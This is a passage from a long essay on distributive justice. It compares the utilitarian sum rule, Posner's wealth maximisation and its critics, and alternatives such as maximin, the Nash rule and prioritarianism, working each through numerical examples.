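Someone with low well-being can also have a high marginal utility. Suppose that an illness lowers A's utility by 15 units but that money greatly relieves its effects, so that A's utility is 2√a − 15 while B's is √b. With 60 units each, A has a utility of about 0.5 and B about 7.7. The sum is now largest with 96 for A and 24 for B, which brings them to about 4.6 and 4.9. Here the sum rule closes most of the gap, but it would give the same division without the 15-unit loss. Sen acknowledges that the rule sometimes favours a disabled person in this way, but objects that nothing guarantees it. Edgeworth also noticed that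 the two parts of his definition could conflict. Some people might get great happiness from very little while others gained more from each addition. In that case, he thought the division should depend mainly on the gains from each addition.

Marginal utility can depend on people's circumstances as well as their temperament. Page suggests that money may give more pleasure to people who have friends or family to spend it on. If so, maximising total utility could mean giving more money to popular people than to those without friends.

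### Where the equal-marginal-utility rule goes wrong

Equal marginal utilities guarantee the largest total only if marginal utility diminishes. The earlier example with squared utilities, where equal shares gave the smallest total, also fits a drug that does more good as it builds up in the body. If two patients split ten doses equally, their total utility is 50, but if one patient gets all ten, it is 100.

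The marginal utility of money can also increase over some range. If two stranded travellers have 50 dollars each and a ticket home costs 100, they can get one person home only by pooling their money. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used thresholds like this to argue that an extra dollar may do more for someone who already has more. Edgeworth accepted that a larger income can make new pleasures possible, such as travel, and that even equally capable people might then receive unequal means. Venkatesh replies that studies within countries generally find that health and self-reported well-being rise with income at a diminishing rate. This is good evidence about the overall pattern, but an average curve can be smooth even if many individuals face thresholds.

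The equality can also fail when marginal utility diminishes for everyone. Suppose A's marginal utility starts at 10 and drops by 1 for each unit A receives, while B's starts at 3 and drops at the same rate. With 5 units to share, the best division gives them all to A. A's marginal utility is then still 5, while B's is 3. Moving more units to A would narrow the gap, but B has none to give. B gets something only when the stock exceeds 7 units. With 9 units, A gets 8 and B gets 1, and both have a marginal utility of 2.

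Edgeworth's procedure has the same feature, since for a while only the most capable group receives anything. When a resource is divisible and has diminishing marginal utility, the total is largest exactly when everyone who receives some of it has the same marginal utility and nobody who receives none has a higher one.

Under the sum rule, a larger stock can leave someone with less. Suppose that A's benefit is the square of the number of doses, while B gets 6 units of utility from each dose. With 5 doses, giving them all to B produces the highest total, 30, while giving them all to A produces 25. With 8 doses, giving them all to A produces the highest total, 64, while giving them all to B produces 48. B therefore goes from 5 doses to none when three more arrive, and has reason to prefer the smaller supply.

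If marginal utility diminishes for everyone, nobody's share shrinks when the stock grows and is divided to give the highest total utility. Suppose the stock grew and Ben's share shrank. Someone else's share must have grown, so her marginal utility would be lower than before and Ben's would be higher. If the old division was the best one, moving units from her back to Ben would now raise the total, so the new division can't be the best.

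### Status, envy and social relations

So far each person's utility has depended only on her own share. Utilitarians have long had another reason to favour equality, because people are also affected by what others have. Hare's argument about envy and hatred is one version. Pigou thought that much of the satisfaction from a large income comes from having more than other people. He quoted the Italian writer Rignano, who claimed that a man who wants to look twice as rich as his neighbour is just as satisfied with ten things when his neighbour has five as with a hundred when his neighbour has fifty. If the government reduces all large incomes together, the rich keep this part of their satisfaction, so they lose less from a transfer than diminishing marginal utility alone would suggest.

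Venkatesh updates the argument with survey evidence. In one study he cites, by Blanchflower and Oswald, people's reported well-being depends on both their absolute and their relative income. In another, by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, relative income accounts for all of the apparent effect of absolute income. Neither result is enough to show that equality raises total utility, because when a poor person moves up relative to a rich one, the rich one moves down, and the gain and loss might cancel out. Venkatesh's argument therefore requires relative poverty to hurt more than relative wealth helps, and he cites some evidence that it does.

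He also relies on Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who found that nearly all the problems that are more common among poorer people, such as violence and poor health, are also more common in more unequal societies. They argue that relative poverty exposes people to domination, low status and anxiety about their position, and that the resulting stress makes them ill. This may well be true, but diminishing returns to income would produce part of the pattern even without this stress. If an extra dollar improves the health of the poor more than that of the rich, a country that spreads the same income less evenly will have worse average health, even if nobody compares themselves with anyone else.

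Studies of reported well-being across countries are no clearer. Venkatesh acknowledges that some find higher well-being in unequal countries, some find lower, and some find no relationship. He suggests that cultures differ in how people answer such surveys, and that inequality in poorer countries may be a sign of rapid growth. Studies that follow one country over time, or compare regions within it, fit his view better.

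If relative wealth matters in this way, the sum rule can favour equality more strongly than diminishing marginal utility alone would justify. Suppose one rich household and three poor ones all lose money under a policy. The rich household loses 4 units of utility. Each poor household loses half a unit because it has less to spend, but gains 2 because the gap in status has narrowed. Together the poor households gain 4.5 units, so total utility rises by 0.5 although everybody has less money. A rule that maximised the wealth of the poorest household would reject this policy.

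Some side effects count against redistribution. Guidi describes Bentham's view that losing something hurts more than gaining the same thing helps, partly because disappointed expectations are painful. Taking property from some people also makes others fear that they will be next, and may discourage them from working. For these reasons Bentham gave security of property priority over equality. He hoped for a smooth gradation of fortunes from top to bottom rather than equal fortunes for everyone.

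### Is utilitarianism a form of egalitarianism?

Venkatesh thinks that these reasons make utilitarianism an egalitarian theory in its own right. He accepts that it gives no weight to how a fixed total of well-being is distributed, but denies that egalitarians must care about that. He imagines a rich and powerful man whose migraines make his life worse than that of the woman who cleans his office. She has a thousandth of his wealth and faces discrimination, but she is healthy and has a happy family. Someone who wanted to equalise well-being would have some reason to cut her wages and let him keep the difference. Most people would find this offensive and call it a violation of equality. In his view, egalitarians are united by seeing reasons to reduce inequalities of wealth, and utilitarians see such reasons too.

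The example shows that people who call themselves egalitarians care about more than well-being, but not that they are indifferent to how well-being is distributed. Someone could think the man's migraines give him a claim to help, such as better medical treatment, and still object to taking the money from his cleaner.

One objection to Venkatesh is that a utilitarian wants whichever distribution of wealth yields the most total utility, whether or not it is equal. He answers that egalitarians in general accept some inequality for the sake of other goods. Rawls, for example, allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Venkatesh also denies that the link between equality and well-being is an accident, contrary to Sen's remark about serendipity. People need food and shelter before luxuries, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone who would gain more from moving from three meals a day to champagne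 and caviar than from malnourishment to three meals a day. The need to reward work unequally seems to him less permanent, because people can work for other motives, as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

This is a good answer to the worry that utilitarian support for equality is a fluke. It doesn't address the example of the 24 and 96 units, where the sum rule favours very unequal shares even though marginal utility diminishes for both people. To address that, Venkatesh has to argue that people don't differ enough in what they gain from the same income for the sum rule to favour such unequal shares, and he thinks the evidence on diminishing marginal utility undermines Edgeworth's claims about class and sex.

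Venkatesh's main opponent is the philosopher Martin O'Neill, who calls utilitarianism only weakly egalitarian. O'Neill objects to unequal wealth because it leads to status hierarchies, domination, servility and loss of self-respect. His support for equal wealth therefore depends on facts about society, as a utilitarian's does. Venkatesh points out that it can be less reliable than a utilitarian's. If two groups had never heard of each other and one was much richer, none of the harms O'Neill describes could arise between them, but a transfer to the poorer group would probably still increase total well-being.

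The remaining disagreement is about whether such relations are bad in themselves. O'Neill believes they are, while a utilitarian believes they are bad only insofar as they make people's lives worse. Venkatesh considers this difference unimportant, because servility and domination nearly always make lives worse, and a utilitarian who accepts them for the sake of economic growth can still regret that growth required them. But if a hierarchy reduced nobody's well-being, a utilitarian would have no reason to regret it, while O'Neill would still object to it.

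## The case for maximising wealth, and the replies to it

The sum rule and the equal-marginal-utility rule both require someone to compare what different people would gain from the same thing. The wealth rule avoids this by using what each of them would pay for it. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, proposed the rule in the 1970s as a guide for courts. *The Value of Wealth* (Posner, 1980) claims that the rule explains much of the common law, the law that judges build up from case to case. It also calls the rule "an ethically attractive guide to social policy", and most of the controversy has been about this second claim.

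### What Posner means by wealth

Posner measures wealth by the value of things, and he takes the value of a thing to be the most that someone would pay for it or, if she already owns it, the least that she would accept for it. Wealth in this sense is not an amount of money, so printing twice as many banknotes would add nothing to it. Suppose the owner of a violin would sell it for as little as 400 dollars and a musician would pay up to 700. Moving the violin to the musician then adds 300 dollars to total wealth. The price they agree on doesn't affect the total, because the owner receives whatever the musician pays.

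Things without a market price, such as a quiet street, also count if people would pay for them, but a wish that nobody can pay for doesn't count, however strong it is.

The gain of 300 dollars would be just as large if a court gave the violin to the musician and she paid nothing. This is the idea behind the Kaldor-Hicks test, which economists use to judge policies that hurt some people and help others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. The violin's owner is 400 dollars worse off, but the musician could have paid him 400 and still gained 300, so the change passes.

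A policy's effect on well-being can depend heavily on whether the winners actually compensate the losers. *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (Ng, 2016) gives the example of a policy that makes the very rich 10 billion dollars better off and the very poor 5 billion worse off. The policy passes the test, and everyone could gain if the rich compensated the poor, but without compensation it may greatly reduce total well-being.

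Posner treats his wealth rule and the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test as equivalent. Hammond (1982), reviewing one of Posner's books in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, thinks the wealth rule is slightly subtler, because adding up willingness to pay can take account of who has which goods and how much income, whereas the compensation test depends only on totals. But neither requires the winners to compensate the losers.

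### Why aim at wealth instead of happiness?

Posner's first complaint about utilitarianism is that nobody can measure utility reliably. Suppose smoke from a factory does $8,000 of damage to a laundry and a filter would cost $5,000. A judge who follows the wealth rule can decide in favour of the filter without asking whether the factory owner enjoys money more than the launderer does. Ng agrees that money is usually easier to measure, but points out that the difficulty of measuring utility only makes utilitarianism hard to practise, not wrong in principle. Posner acknowledged that courts often have to guess at monetary values too.

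Posner also thinks that utilitarians focus too much on consumption. In 1985 he wrote that utilitarianism lacks "any direct concern with the productive side of human activity", and that it would be odd to sacrifice frugal people for the sake of pleasure-loving ones. Under the wealth rule, people who want things normally have to produce something that others want. A productive worker usually does others more good than his pay reflects, because his customers value what they buy at more than its price. Ng replies that only a very naive utilitarian would ignore production. If people consume now what they could have invested, somebody will be less happy later, and that loss counts against consuming it now.

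Posner also thinks his rule deals better than utilitarianism with sadists, whose pleasure counts towards total utility. Under his system, a sadist has to pay his victims whatever they demand, and he can't spend more than he has. Hammond grants that this works fairly well for adults who can exercise their rights, but asks what happens to young children whose parents are callous and mercenary, and to animals whose owners are cruel. He also notes that some versions of utilitarianism leave cruel pleasures out of the sum.

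Posner later added that people want things other than happiness. He asked how many of us would take a safe pill that put us into a blissful trance for life. Willingness to pay has an advantage over happiness as a measure here, because it reflects whatever people want. Ng attributes his own reluctance to take the pill partly to the good he could still do for others and partly to preferences that nature and upbringing have made irrational.

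Finally, pursuing wealth may make people happier in the long run than pursuing happiness directly. At the end of a 1979 article, Posner praised his system for supporting both individual rights and the material prosperity on which most people's happiness now depends. Courts plausibly do more good by enforcing contracts predictably than by estimating the feelings of everyone who comes before them. But this argument makes happiness the goal and wealth a means to it. Ng suspects that Posner had something like this in mind all along.

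### Two patients and one drug

Maximising wealth and maximising happiness can lead to very different choices, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two patients want the only dose of a drug, and each patient's utility from money is the natural logarithm of the amount they have, so every doubling adds the same utility. The first patient has 1,000 dollars and would gain 0.5 units of utility from the drug. The second has 100,000 dollars and would gain 0.01 units.

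A patient's highest bid is the one that leaves her exactly as well off with the drug as without it. If she has m dollars and would gain g from the drug, her highest bid b satisfies

ln(m − b) + g = ln(m)

which gives

b = m(1 − e^(−g))

The first patient's highest bid is therefore 1,000 × (1 − 0.60653), or about 393 dollars. The second patient's is 100,000 × (1 − 0.99005), or about 995 dollars. The wealth rule gives the drug to the second patient, as would an automated seller trying to maximise revenue. The sum rule gives it to the first patient, because she would gain fifty times as much utility. For small gains the formula is close to b = m × g, so adding up bids weights each person's gain by how much money she has.

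It may still be right for the rich patient to buy the drug. If the poor patient owned it, she would sell it for anything above 649 dollars, since 1,649 dollars without the drug is as good for her as 1,000 with it. If he paid her 700 dollars, her utility would be about 0.53 higher than if she had neither the drug nor the payment, compared with 0.5 higher if she kept the drug. His would rise by about 0.003, so both would prefer the sale. The problem arises when he gets the drug and she gets nothing, because he gains only 0.01 while she misses out on 0.5.

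### Posner's own example

Posner himself raised a similar case. A poor family needs pituitary extract, a scarce and expensive growth treatment, for a child who will otherwise be a dwarf. A rich family can outbid the poor one to add a few inches to the height of a child who will grow to normal height anyway. Posner accepts that the extract is more valuable, in his sense of the word, in the rich family's hands, and that it would bring more happiness to the poor family.

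He mainly defends the system rather than this particular outcome. People normally get rich by supplying things that buyers value at more than the price. If their money then buys them nothing extra, they have less reason to supply those things. High bids also encourage firms to make more of the extract, and some of it may eventually reach poorer families. People who care about the poor family's child can contribute to the family's bid, and their money counts as much as anyone's.

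These are good reasons to let people spend what they earn. They are weaker when the supply of the extract is fixed, because higher bids can't increase it. The rich parents may also have inherited their money. Posner could say that whoever earned it was entitled to leave it to them, but then the poor family's child goes without treatment because of what somebody else's grandfather produced. Charity helps only if somebody with money cares enough to give.

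### Is wealth worth anything in itself?

Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, denies that a society is better in any respect just because it has more wealth. He imagines that Derek would sell a book for 2 dollars and that Amartya would pay 3. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, which costs less than haggling would. Total wealth rises. Dworkin adds that Derek is poor and sick, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. Total utility falls sharply, and Dworkin sees no gain of any kind to offset the loss.

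Posner's theory gives Derek some protection. Under it, where people can bargain easily, they hold property rights, and anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its owner. A sale shows that the buyer values the thing more than the seller does, whereas a tyrant would usually be guessing. People would also take less trouble to acquire books if a tyrant might seize them. These are reasons to doubt that the tyrant increases wealth, but Dworkin was asking whether anything has improved if he does.

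Ng agrees with Dworkin. He thinks only an extreme miser values wealth for its own sake. He argues that if two people share a fixed amount of a single good, wasting some of it and dividing the rest more equally can be better than giving one person everything while the other starves. Under the wealth rule, giving one person everything is better because it keeps the total higher, even though the other starves.

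### Does the rule rest on consent?

One might instead defend the wealth rule as a compromise between utilitarianism and respect for consent. Like utilitarianism, it adds up benefits, but it measures them by what people would agree to pay or accept, which seems to respect their choices. Kronman (1980), in *Wealth Maximization as a Normative Principle*, rejects this defence. He argues that willingness to pay is a poor measure of well-being when some people have much more money than others, and that a bargain people would have made is no substitute for their actual consent. He also objects that the rule gives rights to people who have the money or talent to bid the most for them, which adds to the advantages they already have.

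Posner tried to show that people do, in a sense, consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, since he accepted the risk for a chance of winning. Posner thinks many legal rules are similar. Suppose one rule makes drivers pay only for accidents they cause by carelessness, while another makes them pay for every accident they cause. If the first rule is cheaper overall, everyone's insurance costs less. A driver injured by a careful driver gets no damages, but she has paid lower premiums every year, and Posner regards the saving as compensation in advance.

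The philosopher Jules Coleman objected that compensating someone in advance for a loss doesn't show that she agreed to bear it. Ng also points out that many people who lose under the Kaldor-Hicks test never accepted anything like a lottery ticket. For example, if a court lets a factory divert a stream, a farmer downstream may lose his water without any chance of gaining from the decision.

Posner's argument is most convincing when everyone has roughly the same chance of winning and losing, as drivers do. It is much less convincing when the same people can expect to lose every time, such as pedestrians who are too poor to own a car, who face the risk of injury but save nothing on premiums.

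### When value depends on who owns what

How much people would pay for something depends on what they already own. Suppose the drug would save the poor patient's life and give her 3 units of utility instead of 0.5. Her highest bid rises only to about 950 dollars, because she can't bid more than she has, and the rich patient still outbids her. If she owned the drug, she would want at least 19,000 dollars for it, far more than he would pay. If he owned it, he would want about 1,005 dollars, more than she could pay. The wealth rule therefore favours leaving the drug with whichever patient already has it.

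This is awkward for Posner, because he wanted the rule to determine what rights people should have in the first place. He held that when bargaining is costly, the law should give each right to the person who is likely to value it most. Dworkin's counterexample was Agatha, a slave who belongs to Sir George. She has no money and doesn't own her labour, so she has no obvious way to show that she values her freedom more than he values owning her.

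Posner replied that if Agatha would produce more as a free woman, she could buy her freedom out of what she earned. She would end up free whoever had the right at the start, so the law should free her immediately and save the cost of bargaining. Dworkin called it "grotesque" to make the moral value of slavery depend on transaction costs, and Hammond agrees. Hammond adds that Agatha might want her freedom partly so that she could work less. She would then not earn enough to pay Sir George's price, so Hammond says that Posner's argument frees "only very industrious slaves, not pleasure-seeking ones".

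The measured wealth in a fixed stock of goods can depend on who owns it. Ng imagines a society with 100 units each of goods X and Y. J thinks one unit of X is worth two of Y, while K thinks one unit of Y is worth two of X. If J owns everything, the stock is worth 150 units of X, or 300 units of Y. If K owns everything, it is worth 300 units of X, or 150 units of Y. Transferring the whole stock from J to K therefore doubles society's wealth measured in X and halves it measured in Y.

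Economists have known since 1941 that the Kaldor-Hicks test can approve a change and then approve reversing it. Suppose Ann and Ben would each rather have one loaf and one cheese than two loaves or two cheeses. In the first situation, Ann has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. In the second, Ann has one loaf and Ben has two cheeses. Moving from the first to the second passes the test because Ben could give Ann a cheese. He would still have one cheese, and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two loaves. If he kept a crumb of the cheese he gave her, both would gain. Moving back also passes because Ann could give Ben a loaf, leaving her with one loaf, as before, and him with one of each.

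Hammond thinks the wealth rule can avoid such contradictions in general only by measuring everybody's willingness to pay from one fixed starting point. He considers this impractical, since the more things changed, the harder it would be to remember what people would have paid at the start. Utilitarians don't face this problem, because each person's utility function stays the same when prices change.

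Posner thought critics exaggerated the problem. He doubted, for instance, that changing the rule of liability for car accidents would affect prices enough to prevent a comparison of total wealth before and after. Hammond complains that this is an empirical question and that Posner offers no figures. Ng accepts that wealth is slightly ambiguous, but thinks it is still a usable approximation because most decisions are too small to change relative prices much. Ng's view seems right for ordinary lawsuits, but not for abolishing slavery or redistributing land, which change what a great many people can afford.

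### People with nothing to bid

People who can't earn a living fare worst under the wealth rule. Posner accepted that they "are entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless somebody with money cares about them. This includes a person whose disability from birth prevents him from supporting himself. Posner admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities", but he saw no way to avoid it that was consistent with any major ethical system.

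Hammond finds this puzzling, since utilitarianism is surely a major ethical system and it counts the suffering of people who produce nothing. Harsanyi's and Rawls's theories also protect such people, because someone who doesn't know which position she will occupy has to consider that she might be unable to work. Posner rejected theories of this kind partly because he thought they gave weight to the claims of unproductive people.

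Posner saw it as an advantage that his rule settles whose interests matter. Under it, animals count only insofar as they add to wealth, so the right number of sheep depends on what one more sheep would produce and what it would cost to keep. Hammond thinks the same logic would let people die, like sheep that no longer give good wool, if they are too old to work and can't persuade anyone to look after them. He credits Posner with honesty and consistency but finds his answer unacceptable.

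By 1985 Posner was describing wealth maximisation as an incomplete guide. He conceded that it implies no duty to help the needy, so any such duty would have to come from another principle. Hammond had already noticed that Posner used other principles when it suited him. Posner thought racial discrimination might well maximise wealth in some cases, but he sympathised with laws against it on the distributional ground that it costs a poor minority proportionately more than it costs the majority. Ng complains that the later Posner weighs several considerations without explaining how to trade one off against another.

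### Leaving equality to taxes

A more modest version of Posner's proposal avoids many of these objections. Courts would maximise wealth in particular cases, the legislature would use taxes and benefits to reduce inequality, and the purpose of both would be well-being. Posner came to favour a similar division of labour because he thought courts could do very little about the distribution of wealth. Ng and the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell go further, arguing that courts should leave redistribution to the tax system even when they could do it themselves.

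Taxes discourage people from working, but Ng argues that redistributing through the courts discourages work as much as taxes that achieve the same degree of equality. People work for what their money will get them. If someone who earns more can also expect to do worse in court, earning more is worth less to her, just as if her tax rate had gone up. Redistributing through the courts also interferes with whatever the legal rule was supposed to do, such as preventing accidents at a reasonable cost.

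For example, suppose a biased accident rule makes each high earner pay 1,000 dollars a year to a low earner, and leads the high earner to waste 200 on excessive precautions. The high earner loses 1,200 and the low earner gains 1,000, so the rule narrows the gap between them by 2,200. Now suppose the government replaces it with an unbiased rule, takes 1,100 in tax from the high earner and gives it to the low earner. The gap still narrows by 2,200, so the reward for becoming a high earner is the same. But each is 100 dollars better off, because nobody wastes the 200.

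Ng published a general proof in 1984, and Kaplow and Shavell made their case about legal rules in 1994. Ng applies the argument to city parking. When parking is cheap and drivers get spaces by arriving first, people with low incomes can park in the centre, but everybody wastes time and petrol looking for a space. Ng would charge enough to keep some spaces free, then tax the rich more and help the poor more. He would also have cost-benefit studies count a dollar equally for rich and poor, and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers. He argues that even someone who wanted complete equality should equalise incomes and not each good separately, because people want different amounts of goods such as lipstick.

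The argument also helps with the life-saving drug. The poor patient's highest bid was 950 dollars and the rich patient's was 995. If a tax moves 50 dollars from the rich patient to the poor one before they bid, her bid rises to about 998 and his falls slightly, so the wealth rule now gives her the drug. The rule's recommendations are therefore more acceptable if taxes have already redistributed money. But if she had to pay the winning price, she would have hardly any money left.

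Another difficulty is that taxes depend on income, not on who lost a particular case. Suppose that ten people have 1,000 dollars each and only one is ill. In the original example, where the drug was worth 0.5 units of utility to her, the rich patient gets it and pays 700 dollars in tax, which the government divides equally among the ten. Each of them gains about 0.07 units. The nine healthy people are better off than if the ill woman had received the drug and there had been no tax, but she is much worse off.

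Ng acknowledges this kind of problem. He claims only that every income group can gain, and calls the result a "quasi-Pareto" improvement because some individuals may lose. The gainers in each group could compensate the losers, but that is still the Kaldor-Hicks test, applied within groups. The result is acceptable under the sum rule in this example, since total utility rises by about 0.68 instead of 0.5. Someone who thinks the ill woman has a special claim to help would want public health insurance as well as an income tax.

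Ng also limits the argument to decisions that don't themselves create huge inequality. He compares a project that gives 10,000 dollars each to a hundred million people with one that gives a trillion dollars to a single person chosen at random. Strict wealth maximisation ranks them equally. Ng prefers the first, because the first dollar a person receives does more good than the trillionth.

### What critics of the division of labour answer

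The argument assumes that people respond to a biased legal rule as strongly as they would to a tax, which the legal scholar Christine Jolls has questioned. People tend to underestimate their own chances of causing an accident, so they may hardly think about the damages they might owe when they decide how much to work. Redistribution through accident law might then discourage work less than an equivalent tax. Ng expects people's mistakes to roughly cancel out, but Jolls gives a reason to think that most are underestimates.

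Chris Sanchirico, another legal scholar, argues that two people with the same income may differ in their abilities or needs, and that a legal rule can sometimes take account of differences that matter for redistribution but that an income tax misses. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this doesn't justify a general policy of favouring the poor in court. That seems fair, but Sanchirico's argument still means that the best legal rule won't always be the one that maximises wealth.

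The most serious practical objection is that the tax change may never happen. Ng criticises the Kaldor-Hicks test because its compensation is only hypothetical. If courts maximise wealth and the legislature doesn't raise taxes on the winners, the poor are in the same position as the violin's owner. Ng considers a judge who, taking the tax system as given, thinks she might as well promote equality when it costs little. He warns that many such decisions add up to an inefficient system, and suggests that they contributed to the cuts in progressive taxation in many countries from the 1970s onwards. He gives no evidence for this, and the cuts have other possible explanations.

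Without the tax change, a biased legal rule may be better than the efficient one. Suppose the high earner in the accident example has 100,000 dollars and the low earner has 10,000, and that utility is again the logarithm of money. Compared with the efficient rule and no new tax, the biased rule lowers the high earner's utility by about 0.012 and raises the low earner's by about 0.095. The tax would be better still, but if the legislature won't pass it, the biased rule is better under the sum rule despite the wasted 200 dollars, unless the biased rule's effect on work outweighs the gain.

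## The case for counting inequality of well-being

Under the sum rule, a poor patient gets a drug ahead of a richer one if she gains more utility from it. But the rule gives no such priority to people who gain less from the same resource, however badly off they are. Critics think being badly off gives a person a claim to help, even when somebody else would gain more.

### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

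In Sen's best-known example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". The sum rule gives the pleasure-wizard more of the income, so the disabled person, who already gets less out of any income, also gets a smaller one. A likewise gets half as much utility as B from any given income, and the sum rule gives A only 24 of their 120 units.

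Sen limits his argument to people who are worse off in total and also gain less from an extra unit. He also assumes that utility is a fact about people's lives, not a number chosen to reflect how much their gains matter morally.

Sen's argument requires only that the disadvantage of A, the disabled person, have some weight of its own. Anyone who gives it some weight will want A to have more than 24 units, and that is enough to reject the sum rule. The disadvantage doesn't have to outweigh the other person's larger gains. An axiom Sen proposed in 1973 assumed that it did, but he came to think that the axiom was stronger than his argument needed.

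Harsanyi answers, in a passage Sen quotes, that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people's "equally urgent human needs". When A has 24 units and B has 96, one more unit would add about 0.1 to the utility of either person, so on Harsanyi's view their needs are equally urgent and favouring A would be unfair to B. But A's utility is 4.9 and B's is 19.6. Sen asks whether the urgency of a need depends only on the size of the next gain, as Harsanyi assumes.

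### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The sum rule seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it, even if its marginal utility diminishes. Suppose the monster takes B's place and gets a utility of 20√b from b units. The sum rule then gives the monster about 119.7 of the 120 units and leaves A with 0.3.

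A utilitarian can reply, as Hare did about the sadist, that people's intuitions developed to deal with ordinary cases, and nobody has ever met a utility monster. This is a reasonable answer to Nozick, but not to Sen, whose examples involve illness and disability, which are common.

### Treating many people as one

Rawls thought that the sum rule takes a principle that makes sense only within one life and applies it to a whole society. A woman may sensibly have a painful operation for better health later, because she gets the benefit as well as the pain. If someone else gets the benefit, nothing makes up for her pain. Rawls concluded that utilitarians don't take the distinction between persons seriously.

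Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, describes a man who imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. If you object, he might reply that you would have chosen this rule if you had been equally likely to be any of the people affected. Parfit doesn't think this answer is good enough, because you are asking whether the man wronged you, and what you would have chosen out of self-interest without knowing who you were doesn't settle that.

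The distinction between persons is a good reason to treat a trade-off between two people differently from a trade-off within one life, but it doesn't settle how. Maximin also makes some people worse off for the benefit of others, and it doesn't compensate the losers either.

Like Harsanyi, Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. But Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls's chooser has no basis for assigning probabilities. She can guarantee herself a tolerable minimum and cares little about getting more, while some other choices could leave her in an intolerable position, such as slavery. Rawls thought that under those conditions it is reasonable to make the worst position as good as possible.

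How far this supports maximin depends on which societies people are choosing between. In the earlier choice between a society at 10, 10 and 10 and one at 20, 10 and 3, many people would pick the first if 3 meant slavery. If the second society is at 20, 20 and 9.9 instead, nobody's position is intolerable and refusing it seems too cautious. Harsanyi would again reply that if slavery is intolerable, its utility must be lower than 3. Sen doubts that anyone can tell what people would choose in such a situation, or that a self-interested choice made in it is a good guide to what is right in the real world.

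Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", such as income, wealth and opportunities, rather than by utility. Once everyone has equal basic liberties, his rule gives priority to people with the fewest primary goods. This avoids one problem with applying maximin to utility, which gives extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with beer and a sandwich. But, as Sen complains, it also gives disabled people nothing extra for their disability.

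Rules based only on utility can fail disabled people in another way. Sen imagines that the disabled person is as happy as everyone else because he is cheerful by nature or has low expectations. Under these rules, he then has no disadvantage to correct. Sen concludes that neither utility nor primary goods fully captures what people need.

### Other ways to divide the 120 units

The simplest alternative to the sum rule is to equalise total utility. A's utility is √a and B's is 2√b, so they are equal when a = 4b, which gives A 96 units and B 24. Each then has a utility of about 9.8. Maximin gives the same division, because any other would leave one of them with less.

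The Nash rule maximizes the product of the utilities, 2√(ab), which is largest when a = b, so A and B get 60 units each.

One can also add up the square roots of the utilities instead of the utilities themselves, so that a gain matters more if it goes to someone who has less. The best division is then the one that maximises

√(√a) + √(2√b)

At the maximum, B gets the cube root of 4 (about 1.59) times as much as A, so A gets about 46 units and B about 74.

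| Rule | Units (A, B) | Utilities (A, B) | Total | Loss compared with the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24, 96 | 4.9, 19.6 | 24.5 | None |
| Sum of square roots of utility | 46, 74 | 6.8, 17.2 | 24.0 | 0.5 (2 per cent) |
| Nash | 60, 60 | 7.7, 15.5 | 23.2 | 1.3 (5 per cent) |
| Equal total utility, maximin | 96, 24 | 9.8, 9.8 | 19.6 | 4.9 (20 per cent) |

Moving the first 22 units from B to A, starting from the sum rule's division, lowers total utility by only 2 per cent, because A and B gain almost equally from a unit near that division. Moving the last units lowers the total far more, since by then A gains much less than B loses.

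The Nash rule gives equal shares here because multiplying all of B's utilities by 2, or by 20, multiplies every product by the same number, so the best division doesn't change. The rule therefore gives no extra units to A for being disabled, or to the utility monster. It is also useful when nobody knows how to compare the units in which people's utilities are measured. However, the rule needs a meaningful zero point. It ranks utilities of 4 and 5 above utilities of 1 and 16, because the products are 20 and 16. If everyone's utility goes up by 10, the products become 210 and 286, and the ranking reverses.

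Equal total utility and maximin often give different results when the total to be divided isn't fixed. If the options are 4 and 4 or 5 and 9, equality favours the first and maximin the second. Sen also points out that requiring equal utilities doesn't rank one unequal distribution against another. Leximin ranks them by comparing the worst-off people in each outcome, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are level, and so on.

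### What maximin sacrifices for small gains

The main problem with maximin and leximin is that they ignore how much people gain or lose. In Sen's example, leximin ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 4 and 1, and also above 10 and 1. Choosing 3 and 2 gives the worse-off person 1 more unit in both cases, but the other person loses 1 unit in the first case and 7 in the second.

Under leximin, the number of people who lose also doesn't matter. A tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs large losses for a billion others, as long as they all remain better off than she is. A natural compromise is to give the worse-off person absolute priority over one other person, but not over several people together. Sen reports a proof that any ranking with this one-to-one priority must be leximin if it covers all possible outcomes and depends only on the utilities in them.

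Suppose, for example, that one person has a well-being of 1 and three others have 10 each. Under the compromise, raising the first person to 1.1 while one of the others drops to 5 is an improvement, since only two people are affected. Raising her to 1.2 while the second drops to 5 is another improvement, and so is raising her to 1.3 while the third drops to 5. If each step is an improvement, so are all three together. She has then gained 0.3 units and the three others have lost 5 each, and the same steps would work with a billion people.

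In the utility monster example, maximin gives A 119.7 of the 120 units and the monster 0.3. This makes their utility equal but cuts total utility by nine tenths, from 219 under the sum rule to about 22.

Rawls can reply that he was choosing the basic institutions of a society, where raising the prospects of the worst-off usually raises other people's too. That makes extreme sacrifices less likely in practice. But this reply doesn't help a hospital or a parent who must choose between a small gain for one person and large gains for many.

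### Gamma and eta

A single formula covers the sum rule, the Nash rule, maximin and everything between them:

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

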